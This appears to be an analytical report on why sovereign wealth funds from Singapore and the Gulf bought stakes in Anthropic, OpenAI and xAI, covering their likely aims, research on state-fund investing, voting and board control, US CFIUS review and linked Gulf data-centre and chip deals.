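GIC's partnership with Anthropic does seem to benefit Singapore. CNA's *AI ‘no longer optional’* reported that the two held an event at GIC's office in April 2026 for about 150 people, including representatives of government agencies. At the event, a GIC executive said Singapore was well placed to become a global AI hub, and GIC described itself as a bridge between technology companies and the region's businesses and policymakers. GIC has also helped Anthropic with infrastructure and expansion abroad, and invested in Ode, a company that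 helps businesses use Anthropic's technology. Private venture capital firms help the companies they invest in in similar ways, because it makes their shares more valuable.

GIC has not visibly given up any return to get these benefits, so its record fits a *w* of zero or a small positive number. Outsiders now have less information to judge this, because in 2025 GIC stopped publishing the share of its assets in each country, which it had published since its first annual report in 2008.

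### MGX

MGX is less likely to have a purely financial aim, given why Abu Dhabi created it. The emirate's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council established MGX in March 2024 to speed up the development and adoption of AI through partnerships "in the UAE and globally", according to *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's board meeting* (2025) by WAM, the UAE's state news agency.

MGX's reasons for particular purchases are vaguer, and an investor with any of the five aims could have given them. WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s first board meeting of 2026* (2026) reports that MGX co-led Anthropic's February round because of its "long-term conviction" about the company's trajectory. The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX touts participation in Anthropic's $65bn Series H funding* (2026) reports that when MGX joined the May round, it said it was excited to support Anthropic's safety and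 interpretability research, along with more compute and new products.

Judged by the prices it paid, MGX looks like a financial investor. It bought into Anthropic in the same rounds as private firms, then added to its stake at the listing, where all buyers in the public offering paid the same price. Varghese wrote that an MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that investing over several rounds had kept its average entry valuation attractive. The evidence is weaker for OpenAI's autumn round, which MGX reportedly joined after other investors had lost enthusiasm.

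MGX's stakes in three rivals, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, could be a financial hedge, but they would also suit a government that intends to use a lot of AI. The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi is putting $3.5 billion toward making its government the world's first "AI-native" one by the end of 2027. Abu Dhabi might want a connection to every leading supplier even if one turned out to be a poor investment.

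It is difficult to find an MGX investment unrelated to a national project, because Abu Dhabi's plans for AI are so broad. Even its investment in Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that grew out of Google's DeepMind, may fit those plans. An adviser to the Abu Dhabi Investment Office, which recruits foreign companies, told The National that the office was helping AI companies expand in the region, and his first example was drug discovery. MGX's stake in Databricks, an American company that helps businesses build AI applications with their own data, is a better example of an ordinary financial investment. Its stake in the joint venture that kept TikTok operating in the United States is harder to describe that way, because the venture helped settle a political dispute in Washington.

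MGX also plans to put up to 80% of its portfolio into American projects. A financial investor in AI might end up with a similar share, for the reason GIC's chief executive gave. But a government can also offer a figure like that in a negotiation, which it can't do with a purchase nobody hears about.

In October 2026 MGX's board discussed selling some holdings to return money to its investors early, according to WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s third board meeting of 2026* (2026). The next month MGX bought more of Anthropic. Both moves are consistent with a financial aim, because funds with outside money have to return it eventually and the new Anthropic shares rose 17% on their first day. Selling an entire stake because it had become too expensive, at the risk of losing access to the company, would be much stronger evidence of a financial aim, but MGX has not announced such a sale.

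One possible side agreement is the one-gigawatt data-centre cluster in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and other companies are working on with G42, whose chairman also chairs MGX. The cluster clearly benefits the United Arab Emirates, but the shared chairman does not prove that MGX's shares in OpenAI helped bring it about.

Together, the tests suggest that MGX gives national benefit considerably more weight than GIC or Temasek does, but not that it has given up much financial return to do so. MGX may have found investments that served Abu Dhabi's plans and were also worth buying for their expected returns alone.

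### MGX's $20 billion gain

Anthropic's listing left MGX with a paper gain of roughly $20 billion at the first day's close, and an MGX spokesperson told The National that the listing validated the firm's strategy. The next day Anthropic's shares fell about 8.5%, to around $88.90, which cut the value of MGX's stake by at least $1.7 billion.

A fund that made this much money could still have bought the shares for political reasons, because the formula depends on the return a fund expects when it chooses, not on what it later gains. Suppose that in February MGX had expected 8% a year from Anthropic and 10% from another investment, and chose Anthropic to strengthen Abu Dhabi's ties with the United States. Anthropic's valuation then rose from $380 billion to about $1.5 trillion in nine months, so MGX would have made a very large profit on a political purchase. Its accounts would not show the two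 percentage points a year of expected return it had been willing to give up.

Other early investors did well too. Menlo Ventures' investment of about $1 billion was likely to be worth around $21 billion, according to Chong, and GIC roughly tripled its money. Poor results are no easier to interpret. Temasek's portfolio grew 14.8% in US dollar terms last year, while MSCI's index of world shares rose 17%. But Temasek holds a different mix of assets, which could explain the gap even if its aims were purely financial.

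An investment can also bring a national benefit that was not the reason for making it. On the day of Anthropic's listing, Abu Dhabi was holding a forum in New York to attract American companies. The investment office's head of technology mentioned the listing on stage and said, "We're privileged to have been associated with this story for a long time". The National describes the two events as unrelated. The shares were still good advertising for the emirate, whatever MGX's reasons for buying them.

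### Evidence from listed companies

Researchers can't separate the effects of skill, luck and politics by studying a single investment, but they might be able to by studying hundreds. They have mostly studied listed companies, because share prices quickly reflect what other investors think of a new shareholder.

Bortolotti and colleagues compared 1,018 share purchases by 19 sovereign wealth funds between 1980 and 2012 with 5,975 purchases by private financial firms from the same countries. They measured each target company's abnormal return, the change in its share price beyond what the movement of the whole market would predict, over the three days around the announcement. The average abnormal return was 0.84% for the 796 state purchases they could measure and 4.82% for the private purchases.

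Most of this gap arose because state funds tended to buy into larger and more profitable companies. When the researchers matched the funds' purchases with private ones that had similar targets and terms, a gap of 1.31 percentage points remained, which they call the sovereign wealth fund discount.

One possible explanation for the discount is that other investors expect the state to push the company toward political goals. Another is that state funds are too passive to supervise managers, perhaps because they fear a political backlash. Bortolotti and colleagues favour the first explanation. They estimate a discount of 5.28 points when a fund invests at home, where its government has more power over the company, and 0.54 points when it invests abroad. The price reaction was also worse when politically controlled funds bought larger stakes and when funds took board seats. If passivity were the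 cause, the discount should have been smaller at home, and the reaction to board seats should have been better because they make a fund less passive.

The companies that the state funds picked also had worse results later. Over three years, their annual sales growth fell by 8.9 percentage points, while growth at the matched companies rose by 3.4 points. Their profit relative to assets fell by 1.8 points, though by then the difference from the matched companies was only weakly significant. Matching can't rule out that the funds picked companies with some unmeasured weakness.

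The study classified GIC and Temasek as nonpolitical and Mubadala as political, using 2008 scores for whether managers make the investment decisions themselves. This agrees with what the five tests suggest, but the scores are old and the study predates MGX. The AI stakes are also small and foreign, and the study found that state ownership worried other investors least under those conditions.

The discount reflects what other shareholders expect to lose, whereas the $20 million in the example is what the fund gives up. A government that overpaid for new shares would be giving the company extra money, which should raise the share price. A government that wanted the company to build an unprofitable factory would lower it. Both would have a political aim, but their effects on the share price could partly cancel out in an average across many deals.

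*Taming Leviathan*, a later working paper by Bortolotti, Fotak and Loss, also found a larger discount for domestic purchases and for purchases by funds from non-democratic countries. The finding on democracy is less settled, because the 2015 study found no reliable link between democracy and the discount. If it holds, it would apply to the Gulf funds.

Dewenter, Han and Malatesta (2010), in *Firm values and sovereign wealth fund investments*, studied 227 purchases and 45 sales. Share prices rose by an average of 1.52% over three days when a fund bought, and fell when one sold. The rise grew with the size of the stake up to a point and then shrank. The researchers see a trade-off, because a large government shareholder can supervise managers and lobby for the company, but can also divert its assets. Slightly more than half of the companies had at least one event suggesting that the fund was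 monitoring or influencing them. This is evidence against treating state funds as passive, but it reveals little about their aims, since a fund can press managers simply to raise profits. The price rises were also smaller than those Bortolotti and colleagues found for private buyers.

*Bilateral political relations and sovereign wealth fund investment* (Knill, Lee and Mauck, 2012) found that funds preferred to invest in countries with which their own governments had weaker political relations. Its two-stage model separates the decision to invest in a country from the decision about how much to invest, and political relations mattered more to the first than to the second. The paper concludes that funds act at least partly on non-financial motives. A government might, for example, use investment to repair a poor relationship.

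Johan, Knill and Mauck found a similar pattern for private companies, which makes their study more relevant to AI funding rounds. According to *SWFs invest differently in offshore private equity*, they examined investments by 19 funds in 424 companies between 1991 and 2010. The funds were more likely to choose private companies over listed ones where relations were weak or the law protected investors poorly.

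Ordinary investors respond to politics too. *Friend or foe?* (Lugo and Montone, 2026) found that relations between countries affect where foreign institutional investors put their money, as they sell shares they think have become riskier to hold. So a link between politics and investment does not by itself show that a fund has a political aim. But it is harder to explain a fund's investments as caution about risk when it moves money toward countries that have weaker relations with its own. This reveals little about why Gulf and Singaporean funds bought American AI shares, because a fund that wants to own the leading developers has to buy mostly in the United States, whatever its government's relations with Washington.

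Calluzzo, Dong and Godsell (2017), in *Sovereign wealth fund investments and the US political process*, found that sovereign wealth funds were drawn to American companies that contributed to election campaigns, and that the companies' contributions rose after the funds invested. The data covered funds from eight countries, including Qatar, Singapore and the UAE, from 2005 to 2014, according to Newswise. The funds' preference for donors grew after the courts loosened the rules on corporate campaign spending in 2010, which makes it less likely that the funds simply preferred large companies, which also happen to donate. But a company with political influence may also be more profitable, so even a fund seeking only a financial return could have preferred it.

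## What a minority stake lets a state do

A government whose fund owns 1% or 2% of an AI company may want something from it, such as early use of a model or a slower release. The fund can vote its shares, ask for a board seat or for information, hint that it may not invest again, or write the request into a contract. Votes give it little influence at the three American developers, because other people control each of them. How well a contract or a hint about future money works depends less on the size of the stake than on how badly the company needs what the investor can offer.

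### Votes at Anthropic

Anthropic's seven co-founders control a single Class F share through Founder LLC. According to Financial Express, that share has no claim on profits but carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, leaving 49.9% for all the Class A shares, which ordinary investors hold.

Class A shares carry 49.9% of the general votes, so an investor with 2% of them has about 1% of those votes. The founders' personal holdings fit this calculation. Each founder has about 3.2% of the Class A shares after the listing, which gives them 1.6% of the total votes, according to Financial Express.

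An investor that bought every Class A share would still lose to the founders if the founders voted together. Issuing more shares wouldn't change this, because the voting weight of the Class F share adjusts to stay at 50.1%, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports that Anthropic warned that Class A buyers cannot swing a vote "regardless of how they vote".

Anthropic has not disclosed which class of shares each state fund holds. The shares MGX bought in the public offering must be Class A, since Anthropic sold no other class there. The shares that MGX, GIC, QIA and Temasek bought in private rounds are probably Class A too. The main alternative is the non-voting Class N, which Anthropic created mainly for business partners such as Amazon and Google. The technology companies in the private placement also received Class N shares, according to Asianet Newsable's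 *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*.

If GIC's shares are all Class A, its percentage of the votes is close to its percentage of the company. Its reported $15 billion holding comes to about 181 million shares at the $83 listing price, or 1.4% of Anthropic's existing shares. The founders' percentages imply about 7.5 billion Class A shares, so GIC would have 2.4% of the class and 1.2% of the general votes. The founders' special share halves GIC's voting weight, but this is nearly offset because Amazon and Google have no votes. Class N shares generally become Class A when an unrelated buyer acquires them. If Amazon and Google sold all their shares to such buyers, GIC's portion of the general votes would fall to about 0.8%.

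Anthropic added the founders' share after the first draft of its prospectus, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer's comparison of the seven drafts. Anthropic filed that first draft confidentially on 1 June, a few days after announcing its May funding round, so the state funds in that round may have expected their votes to count for about twice as much as they now do.

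One way Class A shareholders could still decide a vote is if the founders split. Each of the seven founders has one vote in Founder LLC, and four votes are normally enough to direct the Class F share, though some decisions need more. If the founders can't reach a majority, Founder LLC generally votes the share in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders voted. An investor with 2% of Class A would then in effect have 2% of the whole vote, which would matter only in a close contest.

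The other is the founders' departure. If fewer than three remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Anthropic then cancels the Class F share without paying for it. After that, the board divides into three groups with three-year terms, so shareholders need more than one year to replace all the directors they elect. The founders still run the company, so this is too far off to help a state that wants something now.

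### Board and observer seats

A director can question managers, see confidential plans and vote on major decisions. But the law requires directors to act for the company, so a government could not simply instruct a director it had nominated. At Anthropic, a state would first need both the trust and the founders to accept its nominee.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors through its single Class T share. Shareholders elect the other three, with the founders casting 50.1% of the votes. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the trust has five trustees with no financial interest in the company and expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security. Even the trust has only indirect power over daily decisions. It can replace directors, who can replace the chief executive, but it cannot dismiss him itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire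 The CEO?* points out.

Large investments have not brought state funds a publicly known board seat at Anthropic. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* identifies Spark Capital as the only venture firm known to have one. Spark invested $75 million in 2023, when Anthropic was worth about $5 billion, while GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, has invested more than $4.5 billion since 2025. Anthropic had less need to offer a seat by the time GIC invested. A state that wants a board seat at an AI company would probably do better to invest early.

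An observer attends board meetings but doesn't vote. The role can still be valuable to a government, because an observer may learn of a release date or a security problem before the public does. Microsoft had an observer seat at OpenAI from late 2023 but gave it up in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the companies' relationship. No state fund has announced an observer seat at any of the three developers, but investors don't always publicise these seats, so a state fund could have an unannounced one at OpenAI.

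A supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end its Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to Fortune (2026), which was reporting on a paper that compares Anthropic with OpenAI. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described a stockholder supermajority as a check on the trustees, with the required majority rising over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the worry that such terms could leave the trust with no real power. A state fund with a 1% or 2% stake would be a small part of any such majority and would need many commercial investors to agree that the trust was bad for them.

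### Control of OpenAI and SpaceX

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints all the business's directors and can remove them. Microsoft started with about 27% of the shares but appoints no directors. The foundation started with about 26%, and later funding rounds have diluted that percentage, but its power over appointments doesn't depend on the size of its stake.

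A committee of the foundation also oversees safety and can order OpenAI to hold back a model. So a state investor that wanted a faster or slower release would have to persuade OpenAI's managers or the foundation. MGX's stake is too small to force either to agree.

Investors as a group might have more success changing the structure itself. OpenAI's restructuring depended on agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. A critic quoted by Fortune expects the company to ask for changes if the structure prevents it from listing at a reasonable valuation. Any change might result more from the reluctance of hundreds of investors than from one government's request, but a state fund would benefit too.

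Elon Musk holds a majority of the votes at SpaceX, so he can choose the directors and win any ordinary vote alone. A state that wants something from the company needs to persuade him, and a long record of backing his businesses may help. QIA, for example, committed $375 million to his purchase of Twitter in 2022 and joined xAI's funding round in January 2026.

| Developer | Who chooses the directors | Who controls ordinary votes | What is known about state investors' votes |
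|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust elects four; shareholders, led by the founders, elect three | The founders, with 50.1% | GIC has about 1.2% if all its shares are Class A |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | Full terms undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Musk | Musk, with more than 80% | HUMAIN probably has less than its estimated 0.24% of the company |

### Information

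An investor in a private company often negotiates a right to receive regular accounts and budgets. A government could learn from these how much a developer is spending on chips, and perhaps when it expects to sell a new product. They would not normally include model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) or the results of unpublished safety tests, which the government would need separate permission to see.

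Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, also lets a small shareholder inspect some company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. But in 2025 Delaware limited most requests to formal documents such as board minutes and annual accounts. Trying to learn a rival country's plans for AI probably wouldn't count as a proper purpose.

When a company goes public, large funds tend to lose some of their advantage over ordinary shareholders in access to information. Private investors' contractual rights to information usually end with the listing. US securities rules also stop a company from giving important news only to selected shareholders unless they agree to keep it confidential, and a fund that agrees can't trade on the news. Anthropic's state investors now probably have weaker formal information rights than they had in May, while OpenAI's may still have theirs.

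### The next cheque

A fund can also influence a company without using any formal right. If the company expects to need money next year, its managers may avoid annoying an investor that could provide billions, even if the investor makes no threats.

This works only if the company needs the money, other investors won't replace it on similar terms, and the fund is willing to forgo shares it would otherwise buy, which is harder if it badly wants the return.

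Anthropic does not currently meet the first two conditions. It had $112.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents at the end of June, about 80% of all the capital it had ever raised, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. GIC's entire investment of $4.5 billion was about 3% of the capital raised. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reported that Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments by the end of September. It then raised more money from the public.

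Anthropic's position could change, because it has promised to spend far more than it has. The Tech Portal counts $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Only $69.8 billion of this is due within 12 months, which Anthropic could have paid from its September cash. It will need years of rapid revenue growth or more capital to pay the rest. If growth disappoints while the stock market is also weak, Gulf and Singaporean funds could become much more important to it.

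A state investor can also threaten to sell its shares. A large sale can push down the price, which matters to a company that pays employees in stock. But investors that held more than 0.5% of Anthropic before the listing, including GIC and very probably MGX, have agreed not to sell for up to 365 days. Some shares can be sold earlier, and shares bought in the offering usually carry no such restriction. Even so, neither fund can credibly threaten to sell most of its holding this winter.

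OpenAI is in a weaker position than Anthropic because it is still losing money and had to cut the target for its autumn funding round. A hint from Abu Dhabi would therefore influence OpenAI more, even though MGX is a small shareholder in both companies.

### Side agreements

A contract can give a state rights that its shareholder votes could not. If a company agrees to give a government early use of a model or to consult it about local services, the government can hold the company to that agreement whether it owns 1% of the company or none.

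The difficulty is getting the company to sign. Governments have the best chance when they can offer electricity, land, chips or a large public contract. Buying shares at the same time may make the company more willing, and the two sides can negotiate everything together. GIC already has a commercial relationship of this kind. In August 2026, it formed a partnership with Anthropic and Macquarie Asset Management, an Australian infrastructure investor, to build data centres, according to The Business Times. The partnership gives Anthropic a reason to stay on good terms with GIC, regardless of GIC's votes.

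Some agreements directly change control of the company. *Misalignment Under the Radar* identifies nine ways to give a shareholder more power than its stake implies. They include private agreements with favoured shareholders, voting rights that depend on the holder's identity, and golden shares, which Chinese state investors have used in internet companies.

None of the share classes in Anthropic's prospectus gives a foreign government a veto. An ordinary commercial contract with a state-backed shareholder is harder to rule out. American companies generally have to disclose contracts that are important to the business and significant dealings with shareholders above 5%, but a smaller contract with a fund that owns 1% can stay private. OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so outsiders can't even check for golden shares or large side agreements.

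### What US law lets a foreign state buy

CFIUS, a US government committee led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. It can demand conditions on a deal, and the president can block the deal or reverse it after it closes. The committee's rules give state funds a strong reason to accept shares without special rights.

CFIUS can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business. Since 2020 it has also been able to review some deals without control, if the business works with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A frontier developer may well qualify because of the technology it builds or the data it keeps about its users. For such a business, a small investment becomes reviewable if the investor gets any of the following:

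- access to important technical information that is not public
- a seat on the board, an observer seat, or the right to nominate someone to either
- a role, beyond voting its shares, in important decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data

A fund can receive accounts and budgets without triggering a review under the first rule, because they don't count as technical information. It can also vote its ordinary shares.

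The rules on control separately exempt a holding of 10% or less of the votes if the investor bought it solely as a passive investment. The exemption depends on the investor's rights and intentions as well as the size of the stake, though people sometimes treat it as a safe harbour for anything under 10%. A fund with 1% of the votes and an observer seat at a covered AI company would be open to review, while a fund with 8% might not be if it had no special rights or plans for influence.

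Most filings are voluntary. A state-backed investor must file if it acquires at least 25% of the votes in one of these sensitive businesses and a single foreign government owns at least 49% of the investor. None of the known AI stakes comes near 25%. A separate rule, which can apply to much smaller stakes, requires a filing when the investor gains control or one of the listed rights and the company has critical technology that it would need a US licence to export to that investor. The parties must file at least 30 days before closing, and the fine for failing to do so can be as large as the investment.

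Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom have partial exemptions from CFIUS review for investors that meet certain conditions. Singapore and the Gulf states do not. But in February 2025, President Trump ordered a faster process for investors from allied and partner countries, on condition that they keep their distance from China and other foreign adversaries. In the same order, he welcomed passive foreign investment. In May 2025, the Treasury announced a portal to speed up reviews by collecting information from frequent investors before they file, though CFIUS can still object to an investment.

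The fast track could therefore give Washington some influence over Abu Dhabi, because a fund such as MGX has a reason to limit its dealings with China if it wants to buy American technology companies every few months. CFIUS keeps its filings confidential, so outsiders don't know whether it reviewed any of the AI stakes or what promises the funds may have made.

These rules do little to limit the influence a fund can have over a company that hopes to receive money from it later. That hope is not a contractual right, so the fund can have a good deal of influence and still legally be a passive investor.

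### Anthropic and Gulf money

Anthropic first had to decide about Gulf investors because FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had invested $500 million in the company in 2021, went bankrupt the following year. In February 2024, a judge allowed FTX to sell its 7.84% stake to repay customers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic weighs slate of sovereign wealth funds*.

Anthropic's founders had a right to challenge potential buyers of the shares. They told the bankers they would not accept Saudi money, and one person familiar with the matter said the executives had cited national security. But they did not plan to challenge Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi fund, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic is lining up a new slate of investors*. The Class B shares carried no votes, and the sale valued Anthropic at $18.4 billion. Court filings that March listed a Mubadala company as the largest buyer, at about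 $500 million, or roughly 2.7% of Anthropic.

Anthropic's founders had already tolerated an Emirati shareholder, Mubadala, in 2024, though they had not asked it for money. Mubadala's payment for the shares went to FTX, so Anthropic owed Mubadala no favour.

By July 2025 Anthropic was planning to seek investment from the UAE and Qatar, according to a memo to employees from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Wired obtained. Amodei estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and thought it would be much harder to stay at the frontier without access to that money. He said the investment would probably enrich dictators, which he called a real downside.

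Amodei tried to separate owning shares from controlling the technology. He opposed building large training clusters in the Middle East because authoritarian governments could use the hardware for military power or as leverage over democracies. He argued that a purely financial investment would not give them that power or leverage. He also defended Anthropic's change of course after rivals had accepted such investment. In his view, the company could support a rule against it for everyone without having to refuse it alone while no such rule existed.

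In the memo, Amodei also worried that an implicit promise of future investment would give Gulf governments some soft power, making it harder to refuse them on matters such as data centres. He suspected that the largest investments might come with such requests. He planned to find out how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to them, and to refuse if an investor asked.

QIA invested that September, and MGX followed in February 2026. A person familiar with QIA's deal told Semafor that the fund saw Anthropic as a leader in AI for businesses and in writing code (*Qatar invests in Anthropic’s record $13B funding round*, 2025).

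In *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, an article for The Intercept, Biddle (2026) accused Anthropic of a double standard. Anthropic had argued in a policy paper that May that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI, using China as its main example. The paper did not mention that Abu Dhabi, an authoritarian monarchy, owned part of the company.

Amodei's memo contains a partial answer, since a minority shareholder doesn't run the models or choose who uses them, but it doesn't address the benefit to Abu Dhabi's rulers. Amodei accepted their enrichment as a downside, and it turned out to be large, given MGX's paper gain of about $20 billion. Anthropic could have avoided this by refusing the money, if other investors had been willing to fill the gap.

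No publicly documented case shows that the feared soft power has changed a decision at Anthropic. Convincing evidence would need to include a request from a Gulf investor, followed by a decision that Anthropic would not otherwise have made. The May paper still favoured keeping AI infrastructure in democratic hands, a position that a Gulf government trying to attract data centres would have reason to dislike. It did not mention the Gulf, possibly out of consideration for investors, but it was about competition with China, and US policy already treated the Gulf states as partners. If an investor did make a private request, neither side would have much reason to disclose it.

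Pressure from the US government, which was not a shareholder, is much better documented. Besides the Pentagon's supply-chain label, the president ordered federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's models. In June, the Commerce Department restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to comply. The government later lifted the restrictions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

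Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure on safety and said that the new money strengthened its resolve. The money makes it easier to refuse an investor, but the listing took away much of the founders' power to choose their investors. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, which they turned away in 2024, can now buy Class A shares on the Nasdaq without asking them.

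## Why Gulf states pair shares with data centres and chips

Gulf governments offer AI companies money, along with electricity and land for data centres. In return they hope for computing capacity at home, AI services for their ministries and state-owned companies, and closer security ties with the United States.

An AI company can provide only some of what Gulf states want. The best chips come mostly from Nvidia, an American company, and the US government decides which Gulf buyers may have them. So when MGX buys shares from OpenAI, part of what Abu Dhabi hopes to get in return would have to come from the US government. That makes the exchange harder to trace than an ordinary side agreement, in which the company that receives the money also grants the favour.

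Gulf states invest some of their capital directly in American infrastructure. MGX was one of the first investors in Stargate, which OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank launched in January 2025 to build data centres in the United States. The energy mostly stays in the Gulf, where it powers chips whose computing power foreign customers can rent.

Data centres use a lot of electricity. The UAE used about 173 terawatt-hours in 2025, of which data centres used about 3, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). A one-gigawatt data centre running at full load all year would use 8.76 terawatt-hours, nearly three times what all the country's data centres used in 2025. A five-gigawatt campus would use about 44 terawatt-hours, or a quarter of national consumption. The UAE doesn't have that much to spare, so it is building more generating capacity. One $6.1 billion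 project combines solar panels and batteries to supply a gigawatt around the clock from 2027.

American companies mainly save time by building in the Gulf. A new data centre in the United States can wait years for a grid connection, whereas in the UAE state-backed companies plan the power stations, the transmission lines and much of the demand together. Building costs differ less, averaging $11 million per megawatt in the UAE and $13 million in North America, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE, Saudi Arabia to add up to 3GW of data centre power* (2026). The first gigawatt of OpenAI's project in Abu Dhabi should cost about $30 million per megawatt, presumably including chips, so a saving of $2 million per megawatt is under a tenth of the total.

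### What the governments say they want

The UAE's National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031 aims to make the country a world leader in AI by that year and names energy, logistics, tourism, healthcare and cybersecurity as priority industries. Saudi Arabia's national strategy for data and AI, published in 2020, has more numerical targets. By 2030 the kingdom wants to rank among the top 15 countries in AI, train 20,000 specialists and attract about $20 billion of investment. Qatar's more modest 2019 strategy aims for the country to produce first-rate AI applications in a few areas of national interest and to use AI efficiently everywhere else.

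All of these strategies predate ChatGPT. They explain why Gulf governments want AI industries, but do little to explain why they bought shares in particular American companies. More recent official statements are mostly about replacing oil income. Saudi Arabia's cabinet declared 2026 the Year of AI and described the technology as a way to diversify the economy, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*.

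A country could pursue these goals by renting computing power abroad, which would be cheaper for many uses, but building data centres at home brings construction work, a product to sell and more control over sensitive data. A data centre is also a visible result of government spending, unlike a 1% stake in a company in San Francisco.

### Microsoft and G42

The later deals followed the model of Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in the Emirati company G42 in April 2024, in which the American company was the one buying shares. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud. The companies also signed a binding security agreement that they had worked out with the American and Emirati governments.

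American officials had worried that technology sold to G42 could end up in China. G42 had used equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, and its investment arm had owned shares in Chinese companies such as ByteDance, which developed TikTok. Before the Microsoft deal, G42 said it had sold its Chinese investments and was replacing the Huawei equipment.

Abu Dhabi got closer to Microsoft, an American AI supplier, by selling shares, accepting an American director and giving up Chinese partners. It didn't need to own any Microsoft shares. The break with China seems to have mattered most to Washington, and the UAE made a similar promise a year later to get a much larger project.

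### Stargate UAE

President Trump and the UAE announced that project, the UAE-US AI Campus, during his visit in May 2025. In return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Of all the Gulf deals, this one comes closest to a documented exchange. However, the agreed investment was in data centres, and Reuters does not mention any requirement to buy shares in OpenAI.

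The campus was supposed to reach 5 gigawatts on a 26-square-kilometre site. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for $30 billion with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. An executive at a state-owned AI company said that work on the site had never stopped, and El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described the first 200 megawatts as almost finished. But The National described progress as unclear in late October, and G42 has said only that work is going to plan. Confirmed running capacity in late 2026 is therefore best taken as zero.

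The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, has made plans for the rest of the campus less certain. Iranian strikes in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the Stargate site, which is near an air base that hosts American troops. Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the UAE was revising them. Officials now expect to spread the later phases over several locations, perhaps with some buildings underground, and to add air defences. Dispersal would be more expensive and would also reduce performance, because large training runs work best when the chips are close together.

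The local services are further along. On 2 November 2026, the state oil company ADNOC announced a partnership with OpenAI and G42 to use AI models to plan oil production, analyse reservoirs and manage trade. UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi investment entities also made new agreements with OpenAI on financial analysis and public administration. Four days after the ADNOC announcement, MGX was reported to have bought more OpenAI shares.

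The timing suggests that MGX's investment in OpenAI and ADNOC's contract with the company may have been a package. But ADNOC is a customer as well as a partner. OpenAI would like every large oil company to buy its services, so it had little reason to refuse ADNOC, whether or not MGX was a shareholder. If anything, the contract gave OpenAI another benefit from Abu Dhabi besides the investment.

### HUMAIN and xAI

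In Saudi Arabia, the data-centre plan came before the shares. HUMAIN and xAI announced in November 2025 that they would develop a 500-megawatt data centre there and make xAI's Grok available across the country. HUMAIN then invested $3 billion in xAI's next funding round. The two deals could still have been negotiated together, since each side would have known what the other wanted.

Neither company appears to have announced that any of the 500 megawatts is running. HUMAIN's other projects are mostly at an early stage too. HUMAIN began building the first 100 megawatts of a 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea coast around the start of September 2026, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reported that a $1 billion, 100-megawatt site in Riyadh was still out to tender in mid-October.

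HUMAIN nonetheless aims to have 1.7 gigawatts in 2027, 3 gigawatts by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). The 2027 target looks very ambitious. The Red Sea campus's first foreign customer, the cloud company Nebius, has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 megawatts of capacity, which it expects to start using in stages only at the end of 2027. The ratings agency S&P thinks HUMAIN's projects could add up to 1.9 gigawatts by 2030.

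The chip deliveries are smaller still. HUMAIN's plan with Nvidia covers up to 84 megawatts of chips, of which 14 were due in the last quarter of 2026. The plan reserves a later 50 megawatts for an American client that HUMAIN has not named, and the client may or may not be xAI.

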